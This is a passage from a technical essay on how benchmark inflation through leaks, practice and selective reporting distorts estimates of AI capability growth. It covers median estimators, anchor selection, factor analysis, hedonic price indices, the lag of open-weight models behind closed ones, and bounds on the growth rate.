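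### A false acceleration

The median can also go wrong partway through a period. The earlier table of three AI models and three benchmarks gives these yearly rises in logits:

| Period | Public A | Public B | Private P | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Second year | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Suppose that P is clean and true capability grows by 0.5 a year. In the first year only A is inflating, so the median is correct. In the second year B is also public, so two of the three benchmarks are inflating and the median rises to 0.8. A researcher would report that AI progress had sped up by 60%, although true growth had not changed. Applying the L1 penalty to all nine inflation terms at once, with the difficulties left free, also gives growth rates of 0.5 and 0.8.

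A fit without inflation terms estimates growth as the mean rise, which is 0.6 in the first year and 0.7 in the second. Both figures are wrong, but they show much less false acceleration than the median does. Both methods put total growth over the two years at 1.3, when the true figure is 1.0. Inflation has no effect on the median while only a minority of benchmarks are inflated, and then affects it in full all at once. The mean rises a little more each time another benchmark starts to inflate.

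An ageing collection tends to cross this threshold. Suppose researchers add two benchmarks a year and each stays clean for one year after release. After two years, two of the four benchmarks are clean, and from then on the clean ones are a minority. The researchers could keep the majority clean by dropping every benchmark after a year, but they would then be relying on release dates again.

Another option is to choose the growth rate that leaves inflation exactly unchanged on as many benchmarks as possible. If inflation on the five benchmarks grew by 0, 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, this rule would find the correct rate of 0.5, because two benchmarks show it and no other rate appears twice. The median would give 0.9. But Chen and colleagues warn against relying on so few questions, since removing one of the two would leave the ability scale undetermined. The rule also fails in the second year of the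 table, where the two inflated benchmarks both show 0.8. Because real scores scatter, two clean benchmarks would almost never show exactly the same rise.

### Letting the scores choose the anchors

Test designers often look for questions without DIF by starting with a provisional set of anchors, removing those that seem to have DIF, and repeating until the set stops changing. Wallin and Huang point out that this procedure is circular, because the current anchors determine the scale on which DIF is measured, and those measurements determine the next anchors. The final set may therefore still contain questions with DIF.

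In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how often such a selection goes wrong with AI data. They gave 315 harmful requests in ten languages to 61 AI model configurations and recorded which ones each refused. A request has DIF if it is unusually hard or easy to refuse in one language, after allowing for how safe the model is and how hard the language is in general. Elimination failed on their data because it removed every request, so they instead used the 40 requests with the least DIF between English and the other languages as anchors.

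To check this method, they simulated refusals of the same number of requests, so they knew which requests had DIF. They varied how many requests had DIF and in which direction, and ran each combination 300 times. The table gives the share of the 40 chosen anchors that actually had DIF. In the balanced and one-sided patterns, every affected request had DIF of size 0.46. The mixed pattern copied the sizes and directions estimated from the real data, where 59% of the shifts were positive.

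| Requests with DIF | Balanced | Mixed | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 27.0% | 60.4% |

If half of the requests have DIF, the method chooses the wrong anchor 4% of the time in the balanced pattern and 60% of the time in the one-sided pattern. The one-sided result is worse than chance, since picking anchors at random would be wrong 50% of the time. Requests that have all shifted by the same amount are as consistent with one another as the clean ones are, so the method can't identify which group is clean.

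Benchmark inflation resembles the one-sided pattern more than the balanced one. The simulation also had 315 requests to choose from, while capability scales combine a few dozen benchmarks. The simulation's results for the mixed pattern are less informative than they look, because Zhang, Patel and colleagues estimated that pattern with the anchors they were testing. They describe this part as a self-consistency check, not independent validation.

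### Assuming that inflation averages zero

A researcher can also require the inflation terms to sum to zero across benchmarks. The estimated growth rate is then the average rise across benchmarks, and its error equals the average yearly change in inflation. That error is 0.28 in the five-benchmark example. In the table with A, B and P, it is 0.1 in the first year and 0.2 in the second.

Some distortions could plausibly average to zero, such as a test setup that suits one developer's models better than its competitors'. But leaks, practice and selective reporting nearly always raise scores. These effects would cancel out only if the errors that lower scores, such as wrong reference answers and outdated software, were just as large and grew just as fast, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

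The constraint would be more useful if researchers replaced zero with an average based on outside evidence. If that evidence showed that inflation on A, B and P rises by an average of 0.15 a year, subtracting this from the mean rise of 0.65 would give the correct growth rate of 0.5. Researchers would not need to know which benchmarks were inflated. Controlled comparisons between public benchmarks and private twins could in principle provide such an average, if researchers repeated them on a representative sample of benchmarks and across several generations of AI models.

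### Assuming that inflation has the same form everywhere

The constraints so far concern how much inflation each benchmark has. A researcher can instead assume that every benchmark has the same amount, as long as that amount enters the formula differently from capability. Suppose inflation adds a fixed number J to the logit of every benchmark, whatever its slope:

logit(score) = α(C − D) + J

If capability grows by γ a year and J grows by λ, the logit rises by αγ + λ a year. A steep benchmark then magnifies growth but not inflation. Suppose that logits rise by 0.8 a year on a benchmark with slope 1 and by 1.3 on one with slope 2:

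1. On the first benchmark, γ + λ = 0.8.
2. On the second, 2γ + λ = 1.3.
3. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives γ = 0.5, and therefore λ = 0.3.

Two public benchmarks have apparently separated growth from inflation, although neither did so cleanly. This does not contradict the earlier proof that the scores cannot separate them, because that proof allows inflation to take any value for every pair of AI model and benchmark, whereas the separation here depends entirely on an assumption about the form inflation takes.

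If the assumed form of inflation is wrong, the method can fail completely. Suppose capability grows by 0.5 and inflation by 0.3, both in capability units, as in the formula α(C + I − D). The logits then rise by 0.8 at slope 1 and by 1.6 at slope 2. A researcher who assumes that inflation adds a fixed amount to the logits will subtract the first rise from the second and conclude that capability grew by 0.8 and inflation was zero. The estimate of inflation would be zero however much there was, because inflation in capability units is multiplied by the slope, just as growth is.

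Real leaks probably follow neither form. In the earlier example of AI models that had memorised a fifth of a benchmark's questions, the leak raised weaker models' scores more than stronger models' scores. This inflation depends on a model's score, so it changes as the model improves, even if no more questions leak.

The growth estimate also depends heavily on the slopes, because it is the difference between the two rises divided by the difference between the two slopes. If the second slope is 1.8 instead of 2, the same rises give growth of 0.63, and if it is 2.2, they give 0.42. If it is 1.625, they are consistent with growth of 0.8 and no inflation. To estimate the slopes without using the trend over time, a researcher has to compare AI models released at about the same time and assume that their scores are equally inflated. This assumption fails if one developer trains on leaked questions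 and another filters them out.

Even the S-shaped curve is uncertain. Ho and colleagues compared it with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and found that the curve explains 86.4% of the variation in scores and the line 86.8%. With a straight line, it is natural to treat shared inflation as a fixed number of percentage points. If the two benchmarks in the example both start at 50%, their rises in logits correspond to gains of 19.0 and 28.6 points. If the straight lines are also as steep as the curves are at 50%, a unit of capability is worth 25 points on the first benchmark and 50 on the second. Growth is then 0.38 a year instead of 0.5, which is almost a quarter lower, and the published fits give no clear reason to prefer either form.

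Researchers could use assumptions about timing in the same way. If inflation stops rising two years after a benchmark's release, any later rise in scores is growth. On a benchmark whose logit score rises by 0.8 a year for two years and by 0.5 a year afterwards, growth would be 0.5 a year. But the scores would be the same if growth had slowed from 0.8 to 0.5 and the benchmark had never been inflated. Researchers would need several benchmarks released at different times to tell whether the slowdown happens at a certain benchmark age or on a certain date, and old benchmarks are often too close to their maximum score to help.

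### When the surplus is a real skill

Under all these constraints, the part of a score not explained by general capability counts as inflation. The main objection is that this part may reflect a real, specialised skill.

In the five-benchmark example, suppose that the last two benchmarks test programming and that nothing has leaked. The newer AI model has improved by 0.5 in general and by a further 0.6 to 0.8 in programming. The median estimate of growth is still 0.5, so the extra progress would count as inflation. Because every rise is genuine, the mean of 0.78 better summarizes progress on the five benchmarks. The median is therefore better when surpluses come mostly from leaks, and the mean is better when they come mostly from skills. If three of the five benchmarks tested programming, the median would instead reflect the gain in programming, and the AI model would look deficient at everything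 else.

This problem arises in practice with Claude models. Taken alone, the surplus that Ho and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified could be due to leaked tasks. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares the models' general index with separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. In most generations, Claude models do better on software engineering benchmarks as a group than their general index predicts. They do worse on mathematics, although Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of their general index.

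A leak of one benchmark would not produce a surplus across a whole group of benchmarks for several model generations, so the pattern is good evidence that much of the surplus is skill. It is not conclusive, because practice on one type of programming task can raise scores on several benchmarks that include it. The mathematics deficit adds little independent evidence, because the general index is in effect an average, and a model that is above its average in one area has to be below it in another.

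### One capability or several

How often a surplus reflects real skill depends on how many distinct capabilities AI models have. If they had only one, every lasting surplus on a benchmark would come from a flaw in that benchmark, and the constraints would at least address the right problem.

At first sight, the evidence strongly favours a single factor underlying performance across benchmarks. Epoch AI finds that the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies factor analysis to the results of 156 AI models on ten benchmarks. This method looks for a few underlying quantities that explain the correlations among many tests. A single factor accounts for 75% of the variance.

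Much of this agreement comes from comparing old AI models with new ones. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on nearly everything, so benchmarks that cover both will rank them in the same order even if they test unrelated skills. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined 96 configurations of recent models on 12 benchmarks and found that release date explains about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the 95% interval for this drop includes zero. Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the dominant factor on a leaderboard of open models is largely a proxy for size. Zhu reports that controlling for size on that leaderboard lowered the average correlation between tests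 from 0.64 to 0.48.

Inflation can also strengthen the dominant factor. If leaks raise newer AI models' scores on every benchmark, factor analysis attributes the shared rise to general capability. A strong dominant factor is therefore not evidence that inflation is small.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half of the variance in benchmark scores. A second, of borderline statistical significance, is higher for models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all Claude models. The first component could reflect a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability drives performance on every task, or a "contingent" world, in which the abilities are unrelated but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.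 Benchmark scores would look much the same in both, but the article takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world.

Predicting scores the researcher has held back is a more sensitive test than counting factors. Under the rule Zhu set in advance, the 12 benchmarks have only one factor. Yet three factors explained 81% of the variation in held-back scores on four benchmarks of professional and computer-based work, compared with 77% for a simple average of the other benchmarks. The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods but worse with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

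*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using answers from more than 4,000 open models to questions from six benchmarks. The structure that best predicted held-out answers combined one general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark. It scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 for the general factor alone. Six unrelated factors without a general one also scored 0.95, with a slightly larger average error, but they explained the correlations between results on different benchmarks much less well.

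The winning structure closely resembles a formula with one capability term and a separate inflation term for each benchmark. It shows that AI models differ in ways specific to each benchmark, but not whether those differences come from skill, leaked questions or familiarity with the format. Hardy and colleagues also found correlations between some questions that none of the six structures explained.

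Individual benchmarks show the same mix of one large dimension and several small ones:

- **MMLU.** *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analyses the answers of 1,000 AI models. Ability on science and mathematics questions has a correlation of 0.965 with ability on the rest. That is close to 1, but choosing the top 50 models by total score would still miss 22% of those that belong in a top 50 for science and mathematics.
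- **Academic subjects.** *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) finds that most subjects follow a common trait closely. Mathematics and physics at school and college level depart from it most clearly.
- **Humanity's Last Exam.** *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) finds one dominant factor among 428 questions. With only 29 AI models, it can make clearly separate subject factors unlikely but cannot rule out weaker ones.

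This evidence suggests that one dimension explains most of the differences between AI models, but that models also have smaller, real specialisations. Those specialisations matter here because inflation is also small compared with the full range of capability. A surplus of 0.3 hardly affects the correlation between benchmarks that cover five years of models, but it equals more than half a year of frontier growth.

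Researchers can reduce the problem by applying the constraints within groups of similar benchmarks. If an AI model does unusually well on one programming benchmark but not on the others, inflation is a more likely explanation than skill. If it does unusually well on all of them, the higher scores probably reflect skill, or practice that carries over from one benchmark to the next. However, the assumption that most benchmarks are not inflated is easier to violate in a small group. In a collection of thirty, it holds until half are inflated, but in a group of three, it fails if two are.

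## How far estimates move when the anchor changes

Researchers cannot tell from benchmark scores which of these assumptions is right, but they can change one and see how far the estimate moves. If it moves a lot, the result depends on that assumption, but a small move is reassuring only if the change could have exposed inflation.

### Refitting the scale with other benchmarks

Ho and colleagues refitted their capability scale in several ways. Two of the refits gave new growth rates:

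| Change to the data | Growth rate, units a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Dropping benchmarks at random, 100 times | 0.54 (median) | 0.43 to 0.64 |
| Including AI models from before 2023 | 0.42 | 0.37 to 0.46 |

Replacing the reference benchmark changed little, but that check varied only the scale convention and could not have revealed inflation.

Dropping benchmarks at random changes the evidence but leaves typical inflation in place. Suppose half of the 38 benchmarks inflate by 0.3 units a year and the other half are clean. If all benchmarks count equally and the researchers drop half of them each time, the remaining ones will overstate growth by an average of 0.15 units a year, and by between 0.10 and 0.20 in about 95% of the random selections. The median would look as steady as the one in the table but would still be 0.15 units a year too high.

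Including the older AI models changed the estimate most, lowering it by almost a quarter. That refit covers a longer period, and growth on this scale was slower before spring 2024, so the lower average is not evidence for or against inflation. The older data also contains only around 100 scores.

With the older models included, the distance from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 0.6 units and the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.0. Many people found the first jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second jump less noticeable, or that the estimates for early models are unreliable. Rising inflation could also explain the mismatch, because it would stretch the later distance more than the earlier one. People's impressions are too imprecise to show which explanation is right.

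### Benchmarks that developers report

Ho and colleagues came closer to testing for inflation when they compared nine "optimized-for" benchmarks with ten others. The optimized-for group gave capability estimates 0.12 units higher. They placed one benchmark in both groups as a shared reference and repeated the comparison with a different shared benchmark each time.

To see whether chance could explain the difference, they divided the benchmarks into two random groups 100 times for each reference. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 across references. All are below 0.5, but they come from nearly the same scores, so together they are hardly stronger evidence than one alone. The average p-value of 0.22 implies a standard error of roughly 0.10 to 0.16, depending on whether the test counts differences in one direction or both. The result is therefore compatible with a true difference of 0.3.

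The test also compares levels of capability, while the growth rate depends on how those levels change. If the difference is 0.12 for AI models from every year, both groups of benchmarks show the same growth. But the difference would also average 0.12 if it were zero for models from 2023, 0.12 for those from 2024 and 0.24 for those from 2025. The optimized-for benchmarks would then show capability growing faster by 0.12 units a year, more than a fifth of the headline rate. Fitting a separate trend to each group's capabilities would distinguish the two cases, and the data for this already exists.

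The test is weak even as a comparison of levels, because the shared reference benchmark constrains both fits. In a simple least-squares fit on logits, the average capability of the AI models tested on the reference benchmark equals their average logit on it, in both groups and regardless of scores on the other benchmarks. The difference of 0.12 therefore probably comes mainly from models without a score on the reference benchmark.

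The groups also separate benchmarks by how much attention developers give them, which is only loosely related to leakage. FrontierMath is in the optimized-for group because developers report their scores on it, although its problems are private.

### Removing six suspect benchmarks

Zhu tried a more direct test by removing six of the ten benchmarks that link older AI models to newer ones. All six had shown differential item functioning (DIF) by release year: MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC Challenge. To build the capability scale, which covers 782 AI models, Zhu first fits the ten linking benchmarks, then fixes their difficulties and slopes and places everything else relative to them, so a fault in the ten affects the whole scale.

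Zhu's aim is to measure how fast AI is getting cheaper. Developers rarely change the price of a model after release, but each new model tends to offer more capability for a similar price. A price index that ignores capability misses this, so Zhu uses a hedonic index, which adjusts prices for quality. For each 13-month window, Zhu fits

log(price) = a + βC + month effect

Here β is the price gradient, the amount by which the log price rises with each extra unit of capability. The month effect tracks the price of a model of constant capability. From one month to the next, it changes by

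(change in average log price) − β × (change in average capability)

Quality-adjusted prices can therefore fall quickly either because capability is growing quickly or because buyers pay a lot for extra capability.

The capability estimates contain errors, and Zhu handles them in three ways. The first treats each estimate as exact. The second, regression calibration, pulls imprecise estimates towards the average for models that went on sale in the same month. The third, plausible values, replaces each estimate with 20 random draws from its range of uncertainty. Zhu committed to the third method in advance, although it makes the price gradient look flatter than it is. In each cell of the table, the first figure uses all ten linking benchmarks and the second leaves out the six.

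| Treatment of error | Yearly fall in log price | Capability gain, January 2025 to July 2026 | Median price gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimates | 0.89 → 0.38 | 1.48 → 1.55 | 1.00 → 0.48 |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 → 0.35 | 1.45 → 1.53 | 0.82 → 0.43 |
| Plausible values | 0.51 → 0.34 | 1.46 → 1.57 | 0.56 → 0.42 |

With point estimates, removing six benchmarks changes the yearly price fall from 59% to 32%. In logs, this is a reduction of 0.51, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.74. The reduction is 0.40 under regression calibration, with an interval of 0.23 to 0.59. Under plausible values it is 0.17, with an interval of −0.32 to 0.67, which includes zero.

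The estimate in the first row falls by more than half because the price gradient is lower, not because measured capability grew more slowly. In standard deviations, the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 over a year and a half with the six benchmarks and by 1.55 without them. The gradient is 1.00 with the benchmarks and 0.48 without them, so the gains are worth about 0.99 and 0.50 a year. Zhu adds up the windows one by one and gets 0.96 and 0.46. Average posted prices rose by 0.07 a year in both cases, and subtracting this gives the falls in the table, apart from rounding.

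The gradient's trend over time changes even more. With all ten benchmarks and point estimates, the gradient starts at 1.24 and ends at 0.63, so the price of extra capability seems to have halved. Without the six benchmarks, but with the same posted prices, it rises from 0.27 to 0.49.

### Why a stable ranking is not enough

The two versions of the scale rank the AI models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.998, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. A rank correlation ignores spacing, though, and the price index depends on it. A small hypothetical example shows how much spacing can matter:

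| AI model | Log price | Capability, first scale | Capability, second scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Z | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The two scales differ only in where they place Y. The order of the models, the distance from X to Z and the standard deviation are the same on both. The best-fitting line has a price gradient of 0.89 on the first scale and 0.56 on the second. If average capability rises by one unit while posted prices stay the same, quality-adjusted prices will fall by 59% on the first scale and 43% on the second.

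Zhu concludes that agreement on rankings "does not license claims about levels or increments". This applies to growth rates too, because a growth rate is a distance on the scale divided by time. Zhu's capability estimates have a rank correlation of 0.930 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across 504 models. This is good evidence that the two scales agree on which models are better, but little evidence about whether they agree on the size of the differences between models.

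The capability gain barely moved, but it is measured in standard deviations, which can hide inflation. A standard deviation measures how widely the AI models are spread, and inflation that rises over time increases both the spread and the gain. Suppose models differed only in their release date, with true growth of 0.5 a year and inflation of 0.3 a year. The yearly gain and the standard deviation would then both be 1.6 times their true size, so the gain in standard deviations would be correct and show no sign of inflation. Real models released at the same time also differ in capability, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

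### The choice of the six

Zhu warns that the study's own audit produced the list of six benchmarks, so the change in the price index cannot confirm that they are contaminated. The change shows only how heavily the index depends on them.

The dependence is unsurprising, because the six flagged benchmarks supply most of the link to older AI models. They account for 707 of the 783 dated scores that the linking benchmarks have for models from before July 2024. Removing them leaves 76 scores to connect the older models to the newer ones, which could change the spacing even if no test question had ever leaked.

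The four remaining benchmarks may not be clean either. They are MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems), WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks), and a test by the research organisation METR of how long a task an AI model can complete. Zhu's preferred DIF test, which compares models released before and after a benchmark's publication, could not cover MATH Level 5 and flagged the other three. Zhu kept those three because the exclusions follow the other test, by year of release, which MATH Level 5 passed only narrowly (p = 0.059). The refit therefore compares two doubtful sets of benchmarks.

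For a rough comparison, another of Zhu's refits uses a stricter rule for choosing linking benchmarks, which keeps only GPQA Diamond, MMLU, OTIS Mock AIME and MATH Level 5. Six of the ten again lose their linking role, including four on the flagged list, but the yearly price fall hardly changes. It goes from 0.50 to 0.48 under plausible values, compared with 0.51 to 0.34 when Zhu excludes the flagged six. This suggests that MMLU and GPQA Diamond, the two flagged benchmarks that the stricter rule keeps, matter most. That inference is only tentative, because the benchmarks that lost their linking role stayed in the fit as ordinary ones and the larger change is itself within the margin of error.

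### Open-weight and closed models

Open-weight models trail the best closed models, which users can reach only through a developer's service, and the size of this gap also provides evidence of inflation. If open-weight models' scores on public benchmarks are more inflated than those of closed models, the gap will be smaller on public benchmarks than on private ones.

In 2026, researchers measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on 17 benchmarks. They set thresholds on each benchmark, usually at every five percentage points, and counted the months between the first closed model to cross a threshold and the first open-weight one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and the open-weight DeepSeek R1 crossed some of the same ones 4.3 months later, in January 2025. From about 110 data points, they estimated the current lag at 8 to 10 months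 on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones.

Measuring the gap between closed and open-weight models in months makes each benchmark's slope and difficulty irrelevant, because both kinds of model cross the same threshold on the same test. But it introduces a smaller bias. The first model to cross a threshold often does so partly by luck, and testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models get more chances at a lucky score.

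The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar lag with a different method. It fitted an item response model to 35 AI models' results on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five areas, including mathematics and cyber security. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, was estimated to be about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, the model looked only about two months behind.

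DeepSeek chose which results to publish, so the difference between two and eight months reflects selective reporting as well as any leakage or practice. CAISI chose its own benchmarks before seeing the results, but its chart contrasting the two sets shows only those CAISI benchmarks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro lags. This selection doesn't affect the eight-month estimate, which uses the full suite.

### Eight months or four

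Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, compared with CAISI's eight months. Epoch's index relies mostly on public benchmarks, and Epoch acknowledges that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. The difference therefore looks like further evidence of inflation.

Much of that contrast depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI refits its index many times to resampled scores, and treats an open-weight model as level with an earlier closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the refits. If the open-weight model's best estimate must instead exceed the closed model's, the average lag grows to six months. Calculating the lag from the average gap between the two groups makes it almost seven months, since the gap is 8 index points and the recent frontier trend is 14 points a year.

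The two estimates also measure different things, because CAISI's is for one model and Epoch AI's is an average for the best open-weight model on each day. They don't separate private benchmarks from public ones either, since most of CAISI's benchmarks are public. The comparison within the set of 17 benchmarks is better evidence because it applies the same rule to private and public benchmarks.

CAISI's later estimates of the lag also fall between four and eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performs about as well overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a six-month lag. In cyber security, it matches Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a four-month lag.

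*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber security and gives no overall lag. It finds Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models. Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so it has a wide margin of error.

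Other estimates are in the same range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber index. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had earlier estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

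### Other explanations for the longer private lag

Private benchmarks may test skills in which open-weight models really are weaker. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, all three that test general reasoning are private, so the effect of secrecy cannot be separated from the effect of the subject. CAISI's scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released about two and a half months earlier, show the same difficulty:

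| Benchmark | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 0.69 |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 44% | 60% | 0.65 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber security) | Public | 32% | 46% | 0.59 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 0.28 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 0.12 |
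| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 74% | 72% | −0.10 |

The two largest gaps are on the benchmarks with non-public tasks, as we would expect if public benchmark scores were inflated. But the gap is almost as large on the public cyber security benchmark, where CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the tasks. An open-weight model can evidently trail by that much on a public test.

The two software benchmarks are closer in subject. PortBench asks an AI model to rewrite a program in another programming language, and SWE-bench Verified asks it to repair existing software. The gap on PortBench, the private test, is more than twice the gap on SWE-bench Verified, the public one, which is consistent with inflation on SWE-bench Verified. But the result depends on which closed model GLM-5.2 is compared with. GLM-5.2 scores 42% on PortBench and 75% on SWE-bench Verified. Compared with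 GPT-5.5, at 78% and 81%, it is 1.60 behind on the private test and 0.34 behind on the public one. Compared with Claude Opus 4.8, at 61% and 87%, it is about 0.8 behind on both. Claude models may be especially good at the repairs in SWE-bench Verified, or their scores on it may be inflated. Either would hide a difference between GLM-5.2's public and private results.

Poor hosting could also lengthen the private lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside companies that promise not to retain data, a precaution public benchmarks don't need. A fault in one of these services can lower scores slightly without anyone noticing. CAISI avoids this problem by running the models on servers it controls, and it checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. Hosting is therefore unlikely to explain CAISI's results, although a test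 of short science questions might miss a fault that appears only in long programming tasks.

Finally, outsiders can't check whether a private test such as PortBench grades solutions fairly or whether its tasks suit some models' usual way of working. Leaks from private tests may also favour closed models, because their developers receive the questions during testing. OpenAI, for example, had access to much of FrontierMath. If leaks raised closed models' scores, the lag measured on private tests would be too long, and part of the difference between the public and private lags could come from that inflation.

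### What the lags imply for frontier growth

If these explanations fail and public benchmarks really are more inflated, the effect on frontier growth still depends on which models' scores are inflated.

On one reading, the extra inflation is in the scores of open-weight models, whose developers may optimise harder for public benchmarks. At the midpoint of each range, open-weight models lag the frontier by nine months on private benchmarks and five on public ones. Public benchmarks would then overstate their progress by four months, or about 0.18 units at 0.55 units a year. The frontier consists of closed models, so this would not affect its measured growth, and inflation could be small at the frontier, where it matters most.

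On the other reading, inflation depends on release date and affects everyone. Let capability grow by γ a year and inflation on public benchmarks by λ a year, and let open-weight models trail by L months in capability. A clean private benchmark shows a lag of L. On a public benchmark, the open-weight model has an advantage over the closed model it is catching up with, because it came out later and its developers had more time to absorb leaked questions. The lag shrinks to

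public lag = L × γ / (γ + λ)

With lags of nine and five months, capability accounts for five ninths of the growth on public benchmarks. If measured public growth is 0.55 units a year, true growth is 0.31 and inflation is 0.24. Lags of eight and six months would give true growth of 0.41, and lags of ten and four months would give 0.22. The same data are therefore consistent with the measured frontier growth being correct or with nearly half of it being inflation.

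If only open-weight models have extra inflation, the first reading, closed models should improve equally fast on public and private tests of the same skill. If everyone's inflation rises with time, the second reading, closed models should improve faster on the public tests. CAISI's two reports allow a small check with Anthropic's models, since GPT-5.5's scores on both software benchmarks are the same in each report, apart from rounding. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the logit rises by 0.58 on the public SWE-bench Verified and by only 0.03 on the private PortBench, which supports the second reading. From Opus 4.6 to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, it rises by 0.83 on the public test and 0.99 on the private one, which supports the first. Each of these public-private differences has a standard error of about 0.3 if the errors are independent, and the slopes of the two benchmarks are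 unknown. Two pairs of models are too few to settle the question, but a longer series of closed models tested on both benchmarks could show whether public scores are rising faster.

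## What can be said without choosing an anchor

An anchor is an exact assumption, such as zero inflation on a certain benchmark. A researcher may be more confident in a weaker assumption, such as that inflation doesn't fall over time. Weaker assumptions usually leave a range of growth rates instead of a single one. Economists call this partial identification, and Charles Manski developed much of its theory from about 1990.

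Missing survey answers are a simple case. Suppose 80% of a sample answers a yes-or-no question, and 60% of those people say yes. The share of the whole sample that would say yes is then between 48%, if everyone else would have said no, and 68%, if everyone else would have said yes. A researcher who assumes that the people who didn't answer resemble those who did gets exactly 60%, but the extra precision comes from the assumption.

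Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth applied this idea to difference-in-differences in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (2023). Exactly parallel trends are hard to believe, so their method lets the researcher limit how far the trends may depart from parallel. For example, the slope of the gap between the two trends may change by no more than a set amount from one period to the next. The researcher then reports how the range of answers widens as the limit is relaxed, and at what point the finding no longer holds.

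### Two bounds on the growth rate

Let a benchmark's gain be the yearly rise in its logit divided by its slope. The difficulty cancels, which leaves

gain = growth rate + yearly change in inflation

If inflation never falls on any benchmark, every gain is at least as large as the growth rate, so

growth rate ≤ smallest gain

If inflation rises by at most k a year on every benchmark, no gain can exceed the growth rate by more than k, so

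growth rate ≥ largest gain − k

In the earlier table of three AI models and three benchmarks, the smallest gain is 0.5 and the largest is 0.8 in both years. Growth is therefore at most 0.5 a year. If inflation can rise by at most k = 0.4 a year, growth is also at least 0.4, and with k = 0.6 it is at least 0.2. The account with growth of 0.8 is ruled out because inflation on P would have to fall, and the account with no growth is ruled out because inflation on A would have to rise by 0.8 a year, more than either limit allows.

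The upper bound uses benchmark P without assuming that it is clean. If P had leaked, its gain would overstate growth, so 0.5 would still be a valid upper bound, but a looser one. The researcher also doesn't need to know in advance which benchmark is least inflated.

Disagreement between benchmarks narrows the range. At k = 0.3, the only growth rate left is 0.5. At k = 0.2, growth would have to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.5, so at least one of the two assumptions must be false. We can therefore use the scores to refute this pair of assumptions, but not the single anchor that P is clean, because some set of inflation terms for the other benchmarks always makes that anchor fit.

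### What breaks the bounds

Both bounds depend on extreme values, which makes them sensitive to noise. With the scatter that Zhu estimated, a gain calculated from two single scores a year apart has a standard error of about 0.63 at slope 1. If ten benchmarks are all clean and capability grows by 0.5 a year, the smallest of the ten gains will average about −0.5 and the largest about 1.5. A researcher who ignored the noise would conclude that AI models were getting worse, or that inflation on some benchmark was rising by at least 2 units a year. Adding more benchmarks makes this worse, because extreme gains become more likely.

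The same problem appears in real scores. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the logit rose by only 0.03 on PortBench, a private software benchmark, but by 0.58 on SWE-bench Verified. If the PortBench figure were a ceiling on progress, there would have been almost no progress between the two models.

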